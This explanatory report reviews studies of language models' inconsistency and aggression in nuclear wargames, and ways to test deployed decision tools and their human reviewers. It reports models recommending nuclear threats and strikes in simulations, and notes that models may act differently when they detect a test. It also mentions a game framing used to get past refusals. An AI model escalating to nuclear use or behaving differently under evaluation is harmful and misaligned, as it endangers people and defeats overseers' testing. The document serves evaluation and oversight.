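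Testers can catch some of these errors without an answer key by checking properties that any correct result must have. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) lists several for US income tax. For example, tax should never fall as wages rise, and a couple with one earner should never owe more on a joint return than a single person would. A program that used last year's tax tables could satisfy both conditions, so the researchers also compared their results with TAXSIM, an independent tax calculator, on 2,000 invented returns for 2013 to 2022. They dropped the returns they had prepared for 2023 because TAXSIM mixed the 2022 and 2023 figures for that year.

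## Evidence from military and nuclear crisis simulations

Nobody can test a language model in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use wargames, which simulate armed conflict. Political scientists also run wargames with human players to study events too rare to observe. In most of the studies with language models, researchers have examined how aggressive the models are. In several, they also gave a model the same decision many times, which shows whether a commander who asked twice would get the same advice.

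### The first studies of escalation

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries over 14 days. In each simulation, a single model made the decisions for all eight. Every day, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, including messages, trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another language model summarised the consequences, and the researchers scored the actions by severity. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

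All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. The countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues describe the escalation as sudden and hard to predict. This unpredictability is only limited evidence of inconsistency, because in a game with eight countries, one different move on the first day changes the prompts that all eight receive on the second. Two simulations can therefore end very differently even if the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

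In the same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) summarises the result in *AI Arms and Influence*, writing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues summarise it more cautiously, saying that models can be more aggressive and that their responses shift when the scenario changes. Developers have since replaced all the models in these early studies, but comparisons with human players are still rare.

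### Written advice in a Taiwan Strait crisis

Both of those studies made models choose from fixed lists of actions. Shrivastava and colleagues used Lamparth's scenario, a confrontation over Taiwan, but asked for a written recommendation to the US president. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They ran 20 simulations per model and in each one collected 20 answers to an identical prompt at a temperature of 1.

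All five models had inconsistency scores well above 0.25, the researchers' threshold for a difference in meaning. GPT-4's answers varied most, while those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, both recommended going to the United Nations and talking directly to China, but their military advice was very different. The first recommended withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for the time being. The second recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

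All five models' answers varied less in a second round, which asked a narrower question. In this round, a US ship had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China either called for calm or demanded more control over Taiwan. The answers probably became more alike because there are fewer sensible responses to a specific incident than to a general crisis. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models.

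Shrivastava and colleagues then tested the four OpenAI models at other temperatures. Variation fell steadily as the temperature fell, but at a temperature of 0.2 it was still higher than they would expect from answers with the same meaning.

To measure the effect of wording separately, the researchers set the temperature to 0 and changed the prompt in two ways. For the first test, they reworded each bullet point in two ways and combined them at random into 20 prompts with the same meaning. For the second, they wrote 20 prompts that changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision.

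For these four models, asking the same question again at the default temperature changed the advice more than rewording it did. Rewording that kept the meaning produced about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2, and less than that for GPT-4. Only the second set of prompts had a larger effect, similar to a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for three models and about 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those prompts weren't equivalent, because they described a different crisis, for which the advice should sometimes be different. The researchers list their assumption that it would be the same as a limitation. In the abstract of the October 2024 version, they write that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than temperature does for most of the models, which their results don't support at the default temperature.

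### Repeated choices in 151 nuclear scenarios

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark tests newer models on a much larger scale. Jensen and colleagues, who created it, work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, which has worked with the US Defense Department on language models. Two international relations specialists wrote the scenarios, drawing on published research about real crises, and other experts reviewed them.

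In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate. In one, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the state's nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or the use of nuclear weapons. The other scenarios, 25 of each kind, are about whether to join an arms control agreement, how strongly to act against another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

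These are the results for the escalation scenarios:

| Model | Prompts where all five runs agree | Prompts that mix nuclear and non-nuclear choices | Nuclear threats, share of answers | Nuclear use, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | 11.3% | 1.93% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 7.7% | 0.65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 9.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 15.1% | under 0.01% |
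| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 14.6% | 0.89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 9.0% | 0.74% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 21.9% | 0.98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 19.6% | 0.75% |
| All models | 43% | 24% | | |

As with the split appeals, two runs agree more often than all five do. All five runs agreed on 43% of escalation prompts, and exactly four agreed on another 24%. Two officers who each ran the same prompt once would therefore get the same recommendation about 57% to 71% of the time.

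Some of the disagreements are also small. On 53% of prompts, all five answers stayed within one of three levels: no escalation, conventional force or nuclear weapons. On about 23%, the answers varied between no escalation and conventional force. On the remaining 24%, some answers were nuclear options and others were not. This last group includes the 11% of prompts on which at least one answer was no escalation and another was a nuclear threat or strike. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats, and Jensen and colleagues don't claim that a nuclear threat is always a bigger step than a conventional attack.

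The most consistent model was not consistently restrained. Gemini, the most consistent by a wide margin, recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58% of answers), but it also recommended nuclear use most often. DeepSeek was the least consistent and made the second-highest number of nuclear threats. These two facts are connected, since 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts that received a non-nuclear answer in other runs. An officer who repeated a question after a nuclear answer could often have got different advice from DeepSeek, but less often from Gemini.

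Agreement was higher in the other three areas. All five runs matched on 65% of arms control prompts, 63% of prompts about other countries' nuclear programmes and 99% of those about building a bomb. The 99% is weak evidence of consistency on hard questions, because the models nearly always recommended against building a bomb. A model's caution in one area didn't predict its behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven.

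#### Random sampling and the order of options

Each run listed the options in a new random order, so the disagreement between runs reflects both random sampling and the order of the options.

The order of the answer options probably had little effect in the escalation scenarios. Each of the five positions received between 16.5% and 22.7% of the answers, compared with the 20% expected if position didn't matter. The effect was sometimes large on arms control questions, which have only two options. Llama chose the second option 65% of the time. It would show the same split if it always chose whichever option came second on 30% of prompts and position had no effect on the rest. In that case, reordering alone would produce mixed answers on about 28% of prompts. Llama gave mixed answers on 51%, so order could account for more than half of its apparent inconsistency on these questions.

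Jensen and colleagues have published every answer with the order in which the model saw the options, so anyone can partly separate the effect of option order from that of random sampling. When a prompt has two options, at least three of any five runs must share the same order, and comparing those runs would isolate the random sampling. The escalation prompts have five options, which can appear in 120 orders, so runs hardly ever share one and the same check would need new runs with the order fixed. The figure that combines both effects is still useful for someone choosing a tool, because staff who draft a list of options will rarely put them in the same order.

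#### The country that receives the advice

The researchers changed the countries in each scenario and kept the events the same. Averaged over the eight models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear (threats or use) when the model advised North Korea, and 20% were when it advised Pakistan. The share was about 17% for Russia and France, 14% for Britain, 12% for China, 11% for India and Israel, and just under 10% for the United States. GLM-4.7 had the widest range, from under 10% for Israel to 55% for North Korea. Every model chose nuclear options most often for North Korea except Claude, which did so most often for Pakistan.

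The country is a relevant fact, so these differences aren't inconsistency in the same sense as a changed answer to a repeated question. Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser would know that. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias, but they can't rule bias out because nobody has established how large the differences should be. An analyst who asks a model to play North Korea in a wargame would want to know whether it is applying the country's military doctrine or repeating the way English-language news describes the country.

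#### Added sentences about the threat

Every escalation prompt also appeared in three versions. The first had no added text. The second added two sentences, one describing the situation as a threat to the state's survival and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, for instance by mentioning that some officials favoured it. The third was similar but mentioned a tactical nuclear strike, which uses smaller weapons.

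The strategic version raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations from 15.8% to 24.0%, GPT-5.2's from 12.8% to 17.0% and GLM's from 20.9% to 25.0%. Changes in the other five models were small enough to be due to chance. The tactical version clearly affected only DeepSeek, whose rate rose to 21.2%. The researchers never tested the sentence about survival by itself, so it is unclear which of the two sentences mattered.

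An adviser might reasonably respond to a reference to national survival, because it is a claim about the facts. The other sentence is a weaker reason to change the advice, because it adds no information about what the enemy has done. Staff papers often record who favours which option, and with three of these models, including that record could shift the recommendation towards a nuclear threat.

### Deadlines

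Payne, of King's College London, had models play whole crises against each other instead of answering single questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to simulate an accident.

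Nuclear threats and alerts appeared in every game. Each model made 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side.

Three appearances ended in full nuclear war, one by Gemini and two by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose less extreme nuclear actions both times, but the accident rule turned them into all-out attacks. The accident rule therefore accounts for the entire 14% rate of full nuclear war that Payne lists for GPT-5.2.

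GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used these weapons in all eight. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19 it launched a large nuclear campaign. Gemini had based its prediction on a long and fairly consistent record, but that record came from turns when the deadline was still distant.

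The sample is small, so some of this could be luck. If the deadline made no difference, a split in wins at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time, and a difference in nuclear use at least this large about 0.3% of the time. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, as Payne acknowledges, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. He spread the games over several scenarios instead of replaying one game many times, so the study doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 would make the same choice on the same turn.

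### Prompts in English and Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models repeatedly on a single decision. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a ten-round game against another country, Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and the rules stated that launching them would win the game immediately with no retaliation. The first nine rounds were fixed in advance and, depending on the version, left Alpha losing badly, level with Beta or far ahead. Each model made the decision 30 times in each version, in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

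These are the shares of runs in which four of the models launched a nuclear attack:

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Far ahead: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |

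The other five models launched in most runs in every language, and GPT-5.2 did so in at least 93% of runs in every version. Translation therefore changed the decision only for models that sometimes did not launch in English. It didn't always make them more cautious. When it was far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run but in only about half of the English ones.

The English results also vary considerably from run to run. When far ahead, Sonnet launched in 12 of 30 runs. At that rate, five runs would all agree only about 9% of the time.

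Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the model's analysis made the difference. In the version where Sonnet was far ahead, he told it to write all its analysis in a particular language. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The instruction about reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. A Claude model had translated the prompts, which raised concerns about translation quality, but the drop from 93% to 37% removes most of that concern because it happened with the same English text.

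Sonnet launched nuclear weapons in 40% of runs with the plain English prompt, and in 93% when the prompt also included an instruction to think, reason and write its analysis in English. It would presumably have written in English anyway. A user could add such an instruction as routine formatting and never learn that it had more than doubled the rate of nuclear launches.

The explanation for the Japanese effect is less certain. Touchent notes that Japanese answers used moral language more often. He also notes that in English, the model launched in one of the 13 runs where it used such language and in 11 of the other 17. He suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons associates them with their victims. But models had to state their chosen action before their reasoning, so they may have used moral language to justify a choice they had already made. Some models, however, could have done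 hidden reasoning before answering.

### Whether simulations reveal anything about real use

An officer could fairly object that these simulations don't resemble real work. Armed forces mostly use language models to summarise, search and draft. Real advisers can suggest options that aren't on a list, and commanders have staff who would question a strange recommendation.

As an argument against treating the results as forecasts of nuclear use, this is convincing. GPT-5.2 took part in three of the studies, with very different results:

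| Study | Decision | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from five options | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A whole game of up to 40 turns | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, deadline | A whole game with a time limit | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent, English | The last move of a game it could win by launching | 100% of runs |

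The figures aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when asked a single question. Even so, GPT-5.2 has no single rate of nuclear use. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and the rules didn't penalize a launch. A model that treated the task as a board game would launch, and its answer would be weak evidence of what it would recommend for a real country.

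Fixed options are a weakness. To test how much they mattered, Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers in the other areas. They chose it most often on arms control, where they rejected both original options in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. The two specialists who had written the scenarios compared the models' 40 alternatives with the original options. For 28 of them, at least one specialist thought the closest original option was the one the model had usually chosen before.

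This is fairly reassuring about the escalation results, though the sample contained only eight escalation prompts. It is less reassuring about arms control, where neither of the two options fits conditional cooperation well. A model that would otherwise choose conditional cooperation may therefore switch between the two, and adding a third option could remove some of the inconsistency.

Shrivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models for written advice without giving them a list of options. They still found substantial differences between answers to the same prompt. Their models are old and their score can exaggerate small differences, but the result makes it unlikely that multiple choice alone causes the inconsistency. Lists are also part of real military planning, where staff normally prepare several courses of action for a commander to compare. If a model helps write that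 list, variation between runs affects which options the commander sees.

The simulations left out human staff, which could make them either too pessimistic or too optimistic. Staff might notice and discard a recommendation that doesn't fit the situation. But Rivera and colleagues worry that people under pressure will come to rely on the model and carry out its proposals with little thought. None of these studies tested how officers respond to a model's advice.

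Whether a model refuses military or nuclear questions seems to depend on how the user presents the task, so refusal isn't a dependable safeguard in real use. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he used a game format to avoid this. But Jensen and colleagues named real countries, told the models that they were advisers on nuclear decisions, and recorded only six refusals in about 380,000 answers.

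Consistency also depends on the task. The same eight models were consistent on 99% of prompts about building a bomb and 43% of prompts about escalation, so we can't use either number to predict how consistent a planning tool would be. A real system would have intelligence reports, standing instructions and a much longer prompt. The extra detail might make its advice steadier, as it did when Shrivastava and colleagues asked about a specific incident. It might also add more sentences that can change the advice, like the ones about national survival. The simulations are good evidence that a capable model can change its advice on a grave question when asked again. An armed force would have to test its own system to learn how often its advice changes.

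These studies also can't show whether models are less consistent than people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed many of them. Human wargames have problems too. According to a history cited by Shrivastava and colleagues, computer assistance made play more rational in 1950s games at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, but also led to more nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues report the historian's explanation, which was that players show restraint when a game makes them feel how serious their decisions are. If that is right, a human comparison would depend on how realistic the game felt, and a quick online questionnaire with the same 151 scenarios might make experts look more willing to use nuclear weapons than they would be in a crisis.

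## Testing the deployed system and its human reviewers

An agency has to test the system it deploys, which is the model together with its instructions, documents, software, settings and human users. It can't learn how that system behaves from tests of the model alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, was much less consistent when researchers ran it through agent software than when they called it directly. The tests also have to cover the people who act on the answers, because they catch some of the tool's mistakes and pass on others.

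### Planning the test

Suppose a benefits office wants a tool that reads each new claim and either flags it for review or passes it. The office first writes down what the tool will decide and which mistakes the office can't accept. A needless flag delays a payment, and a missed flag may leave a family without money it is owed. The office classes an error as severe if the family would lose at least a quarter of its monthly benefit.

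The office then draws 200 files at random from recent claims, so that they reflect the operational profile. It also needs correct answers, and past decisions are a poor source of them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, a ruling for the creditor when the debtor doesn't respond. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. To build a better answer key, they had three law students check each case independently against written guidelines, and used the majority answer. Each check took 14 minutes on average. At that speed, checking each of the 200 benefit files three times would take about 140 hours.

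Next, the office writes eight versions of each claimant's statement, including one that reads as if an adviser had drafted it, one as if the claimant had typed it on a phone, and one as if an interpreter had translated it. Benefits specialists confirm that all eight state the same facts. Jensen and colleagues had at least two experts other than the author review each of their nuclear scenarios, and the office could do the same with its rewordings. The specialists also write some versions in which a changed fact should change the answer, such as a son moving out in March instead of May. Without these versions, a tool that ignored the statement would appear robust to rewording.

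The office puts every version through the same templates, document search and settings that caseworkers will use. Ten runs of each of the eight equivalent versions make

200 × 8 × 10 = 16,000 calls

and the versions with changed facts need some extra ones. Software can mark the answers, because each is either "flag" or "pass". The office reports accuracy, agreement between identical runs, agreement between wordings, refusals and, as a separate figure, severe errors. Jensen and colleagues also counted refusals separately from technical failures, such as answers that ran out of space, which is useful because the two need different repairs.

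The office sets its limits before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it would be tempting to accept whatever score the tool got. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent moves from a pilot into full use. There seems to be no agreed threshold for how consistent a legal, administrative or military tool must be.

### What the results would permit

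In this invented example, the tool answers every time, and the 200 files fall into five groups. The last column shows how accurate the tool would be if the office ran each claim five times with the same wording and took the majority answer.

| How the tool does on the file | Files | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every run | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong on every run | 16 | 0% | 0% |
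| Always right in six wordings, always wrong in two | 20 | 75% | 75% |
| Right in 80% of runs, whatever the wording | 10 | 80% | 94% |
| Right in 30% of runs, whatever the wording | 4 | 30% | 16% |
| All files | 200 | 87.1% | 87.5% |

Suppose the two troublesome wordings are always the phone version and the interpreter's version. The tool is then right 89.6% of the time with the other six wordings and 79.6% with these two. Suppose also that three of the 200 files produce severe errors.

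The office had considered two uses. In the first, caseworkers still read every claim and the tool only decides which ones they read first. In the second, the office pays unflagged claims without any review. The limits below are purely illustrative:

| Measure | Result | Limit for ordering the queue | Limit for paying without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% (±4 points) | at least 80% | at least 95% |
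| Accuracy in the worst wordings | 79.6% (±5 points) | at least 80% | at least 95% |
| Agreement between identical runs | 97.6% (±1 point) | at least 95% | at least 99% |
| Agreement between wordings | 93.3% (±2 points) | at least 90% | at least 99% |
| Severe errors, upper limit | 3.8% | at most 5% | at most 0.1% |

The tool fails every limit for paying claims without review, but only one of the limits for ordering the queue. That one failure matters even though a caseworker will eventually read every claim, because problem claims from people who write on a phone or need an interpreter would be left at the back of the queue more often. The office should fix this before using the tool, or keep these people's claims out of it.

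The margins of error are wide because the test used only 200 files, and extra runs of the same file do little to narrow them. For the same reason, no result from this test could have permitted payment without review. Even with no severe errors in 200 files, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. To bring that upper limit below 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 different files, again with no severe errors. Running each of them once would take less than a fifth as many calls as the original test, but the experts would have to check 15 times as many files.

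### Remedies for inconsistency

A standard form could help with the 20 files on which wording matters. If the form asks for the date the son moved out, the tool no longer has to find it in a paragraph. If this fixed 10 of the 20 files, accuracy with the two worst wordings would rise from 79.6% to 84.6%. Staff can also use standard prompts, so that caseworkers don't word the same question differently. But a form won't have a question for everything a claimant needs to explain, and some people will misread the questions it does have. A standard prompt may also be badly worded.

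Majority voting reduces the variation between runs but barely improves accuracy here. It raises accuracy on the ten files that the tool usually gets right, but on the four that the tool usually gets wrong, it lowers the claimant's chance of a correct answer from 30% to 16%. Voting does not change the result for the 16 files on which every run is wrong.

The office could instead take a vote across wordings. If it ran all eight versions of each statement once, the 20 files that depend on wording would come out right by six votes to two. But in real use each claim arrives in one version, so a model would have to write the other seven and might change a fact in the process. And if most of the wordings led to the wrong answer, the vote would produce that answer every time.

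The result of a vote also depends on how ties are handled. Feng and colleagues had models judge which of two answers was better, using four calls that covered two wordings and both orders of the answers. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6 from 1 to 0, the share of tied votes rose from 19% to 39%. In nearly all the ties at temperature 0, the model had chosen whichever answer came first. Breaking ties at random instead of leaving them undecided changed the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. For each of five settings, the researchers then used earlier measurements to choose between a single call and a vote. On 120 new items, their choices were on average 5.9 points more accurate than the alternatives, so an agency should test whether voting helps its own tool before paying for it.

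Another option is to show caseworkers the disagreement, with a message such as "7 of 10 runs flagged this claim". This helps on the 14 files where runs with the same wording differ. In the example, however, about four-fifths of the tool's errors are on files where all ten such runs would match. A caseworker who saw "10 of 10" on those files might check them less carefully than if they saw no count. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) similarly found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

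The tool could also abstain when its runs disagree and hand the claim to a caseworker without a recommendation. Feng and colleagues measure the cost of this as

loss = share of wrong answers + c × share of abstentions

where c is the cost of handing over a case, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. Without abstaining, the tool in the example gets an average of 25.8 of the 200 files wrong. If it abstained on all 14 files where identical runs differ, it would get 21 wrong. Avoiding 4.8 errors would take 14 abstentions, so abstaining is worthwhile if c is below 4.8/14, or about a third. A severe error probably costs far more than three times a caseworker's review, but a needless flag may not.

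Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. That works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. If the benefits office treated agreement between runs as confidence, it would automate its decisions on the 16 files that the tool always gets wrong.

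### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes acting on incorrect advice from missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A caseworker makes the first kind of mistake by following a bad recommendation, and the second by overlooking an error in a claim that the tool passed.

Testers can measure how well reviewers use advice by giving them some recommendations that the testers know are wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of correct ones that they reject. A test should report both, because a reviewer who rejected everything would show no over-reliance.

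*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits example. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Those who worked alone got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were correct. Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time got 76% right.

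Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 20% with a wrong one. If a chatbot's answer to one of these questions switched between correct and wrong across runs, a client's chance of good advice would therefore move between 73% and about 20%. The caseworkers would reduce the effect of the inconsistency by about half.

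On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds, although only four of the 35 questions were easy. Caseworkers also ignored good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Their opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, whereas at work they could consult a manual. More than a third also failed an attention check, but the researchers think busy caseworkers are often just as distracted at work.

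Results from law are more encouraging. Worledge and colleagues built a tool that checks debt cases against a list of legal requirements and highlights the passages in the court papers that support each recommendation. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The students had more time than court staff, who spend about four minutes each on cases that average 55 pages. Worledge's team also describes an earlier experiment in which highlighting passages in legal complaints reduced reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is a reason for caution about tools that give a judge or caseworker only a summary.

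*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, found no sign that judges rely too much on risk assessment tools, and cites evidence that the tools' influence fell over time. However, a judge may find it easier to overrule a risk assessment than a well-argued draft written by a language model.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a study in which 236 cadets at the US Army's academy, West Point, had a few seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education. These estimates adjust for differences between the groups and cover only the easier rounds.

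The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may account for some of it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The number of trials in the calculation roughly matches the total number of easier trials with AI advice.

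Experiments with the public may overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker effects. But Gosciak and colleagues also tested professionals and found a large effect. An agency would have to test its own reviewers to find out which result applies to them.

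### What a reviewer can see in one run

A reviewer who sees one run can notice that an answer is wrong or badly argued, but cannot tell whether the next run would be different. Over many months, a caseworker might notice that the tool had treated two similar claims differently. But real claims are rarely identical, so some difference in the facts could usually explain it.

The expert review of the split appeals suggested that careful reading may not solve this, and extra explanation from a model doesn't reliably help either. *From Text to Trust* tested whether a language model's analysis helped people decide when to follow another AI's recommendations, and found no significant change in their accuracy or reliance.

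Reviewers can protect themselves better by reaching their own decision before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It also gives the agency independent answers to check the tool against. But it saves no time, so the benefits office could require it only for a random tenth of claims and for every claim where an error would be severe.

Citations make an answer quicker to check. A caseworker can click on a quoted date and see whether it is right. This is useful because people were less likely to correct a mistake when correcting it took effort, in an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But citations only cover what the tool mentioned, so if a summary leaves out an arrest, the caseworker has no citation to check.

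Public confidence is weak evidence that human review works. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human had the final say over the algorithm's recommendation, even if that person barely examined it. This was only partly true for some groups. A court could therefore satisfy many people by having someone sign off on the algorithm's recommendations, without catching any more errors.

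### Whether the model behaves the same way outside the test

Test results are a good guide to real use only if the model handles test cases as it would real ones. Developers have reported that some recent models have generated reasoning that includes statements that they seem to be in a test. A model that detects a test might follow its instructions more carefully than usual, or look for ways to score highly.

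The way a task looks can change what a model does, as it did with the GAIA agents that looked up answers online and the models that refused to discuss a nuclear strike until Touchent presented it as a game. Neither case shows that a model would deliberately behave well for testers and badly in a benefits office. But invented claims with tidy names and round numbers don't look like real ones, so a model may handle them differently.

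The office can check for this by taking, say, 500 claims that the tool has already handled in live use and running each one once through the test system. In the earlier example, 97.6% of identical runs agreed, so about 12 of the 500 answers should differ from the original ones. If 40 differed, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The office would still have to find out whether the cause was the model recognising the test, different settings or a change made by the supplier.

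### Retesting and monitoring

The office should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the documents that the tool searches. It should compare the results file by file, because the accuracy score can stay the same while different claimants get wrong answers. The office also needs files that nobody used while improving the tool, since instructions written to fix errors on particular files will do well on those files. Worledge and colleagues developed their tool on 20 cases and kept the other 168 for evaluation.

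Rabanser and colleagues also recommend retesting over time, even if the agency has changed nothing, because outside conditions change. A new benefit rule can make a previously correct answer wrong, and a supplier can update a model without notice.

Monitoring a deployed tool covers cases that no test included. A simple method that needs no answer key is to run a random 2% of live claims a second time in the background and count how often the answers differ. An office with 50,000 claims a year would get 1,000 pairs, and if the answers differed in 30 of them, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 2% and 4%. Rerunning claims wouldn't reveal errors that the tool repeats, so experts also need to check a random sample, including claims that the tool passed. If caseworkers see only flagged claims, nobody will notice the ones it should have flagged.

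Many offices would also track how often caseworkers overrule the tool, but that number is hard to interpret because it falls both when the tool improves and when caseworkers stop checking. To tell these apart, a supervisor can occasionally insert a recommendation known to be wrong, see whether the caseworker catches it, and correct it before any decision goes out.

The way people use a tool can change too. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, a field experiment with 1,559 Pakistani judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) found that judges given an AI assistant along with training in its use were more likely to adopt it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a benefits chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. If caseworkers come to use a tool only for the claims they find hardest, those claims will be harder overall than the ones the office tested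 it on, and its error rate may rise even though the tool hasn't changed.

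## What laws, standards and procurement rules require

Many laws and policies call for accurate, robust or reliable AI. None of those in the table below seems to explicitly call for tests that repeat or reword the same question, although several are broad enough for a regulator, buyer or judge to ask for such tests.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Usually the supplier, then national regulators | Law, but applies from December 2027 |
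| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | The agency itself | Issued April 2025 |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Federal agencies that buy language models | The agency itself | Issued December 2025, expires after two years |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Nobody (voluntary guidance) | Nobody | Draft of January 2026 |
| Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | People who offer AI output as evidence in US federal courts | The trial judge | Not adopted |
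| US Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department | Military testers and senior officials | Reissued January 2023 |
| UK JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence | The ministry itself | Issued November 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The state attorney general | In force since January 2026 |

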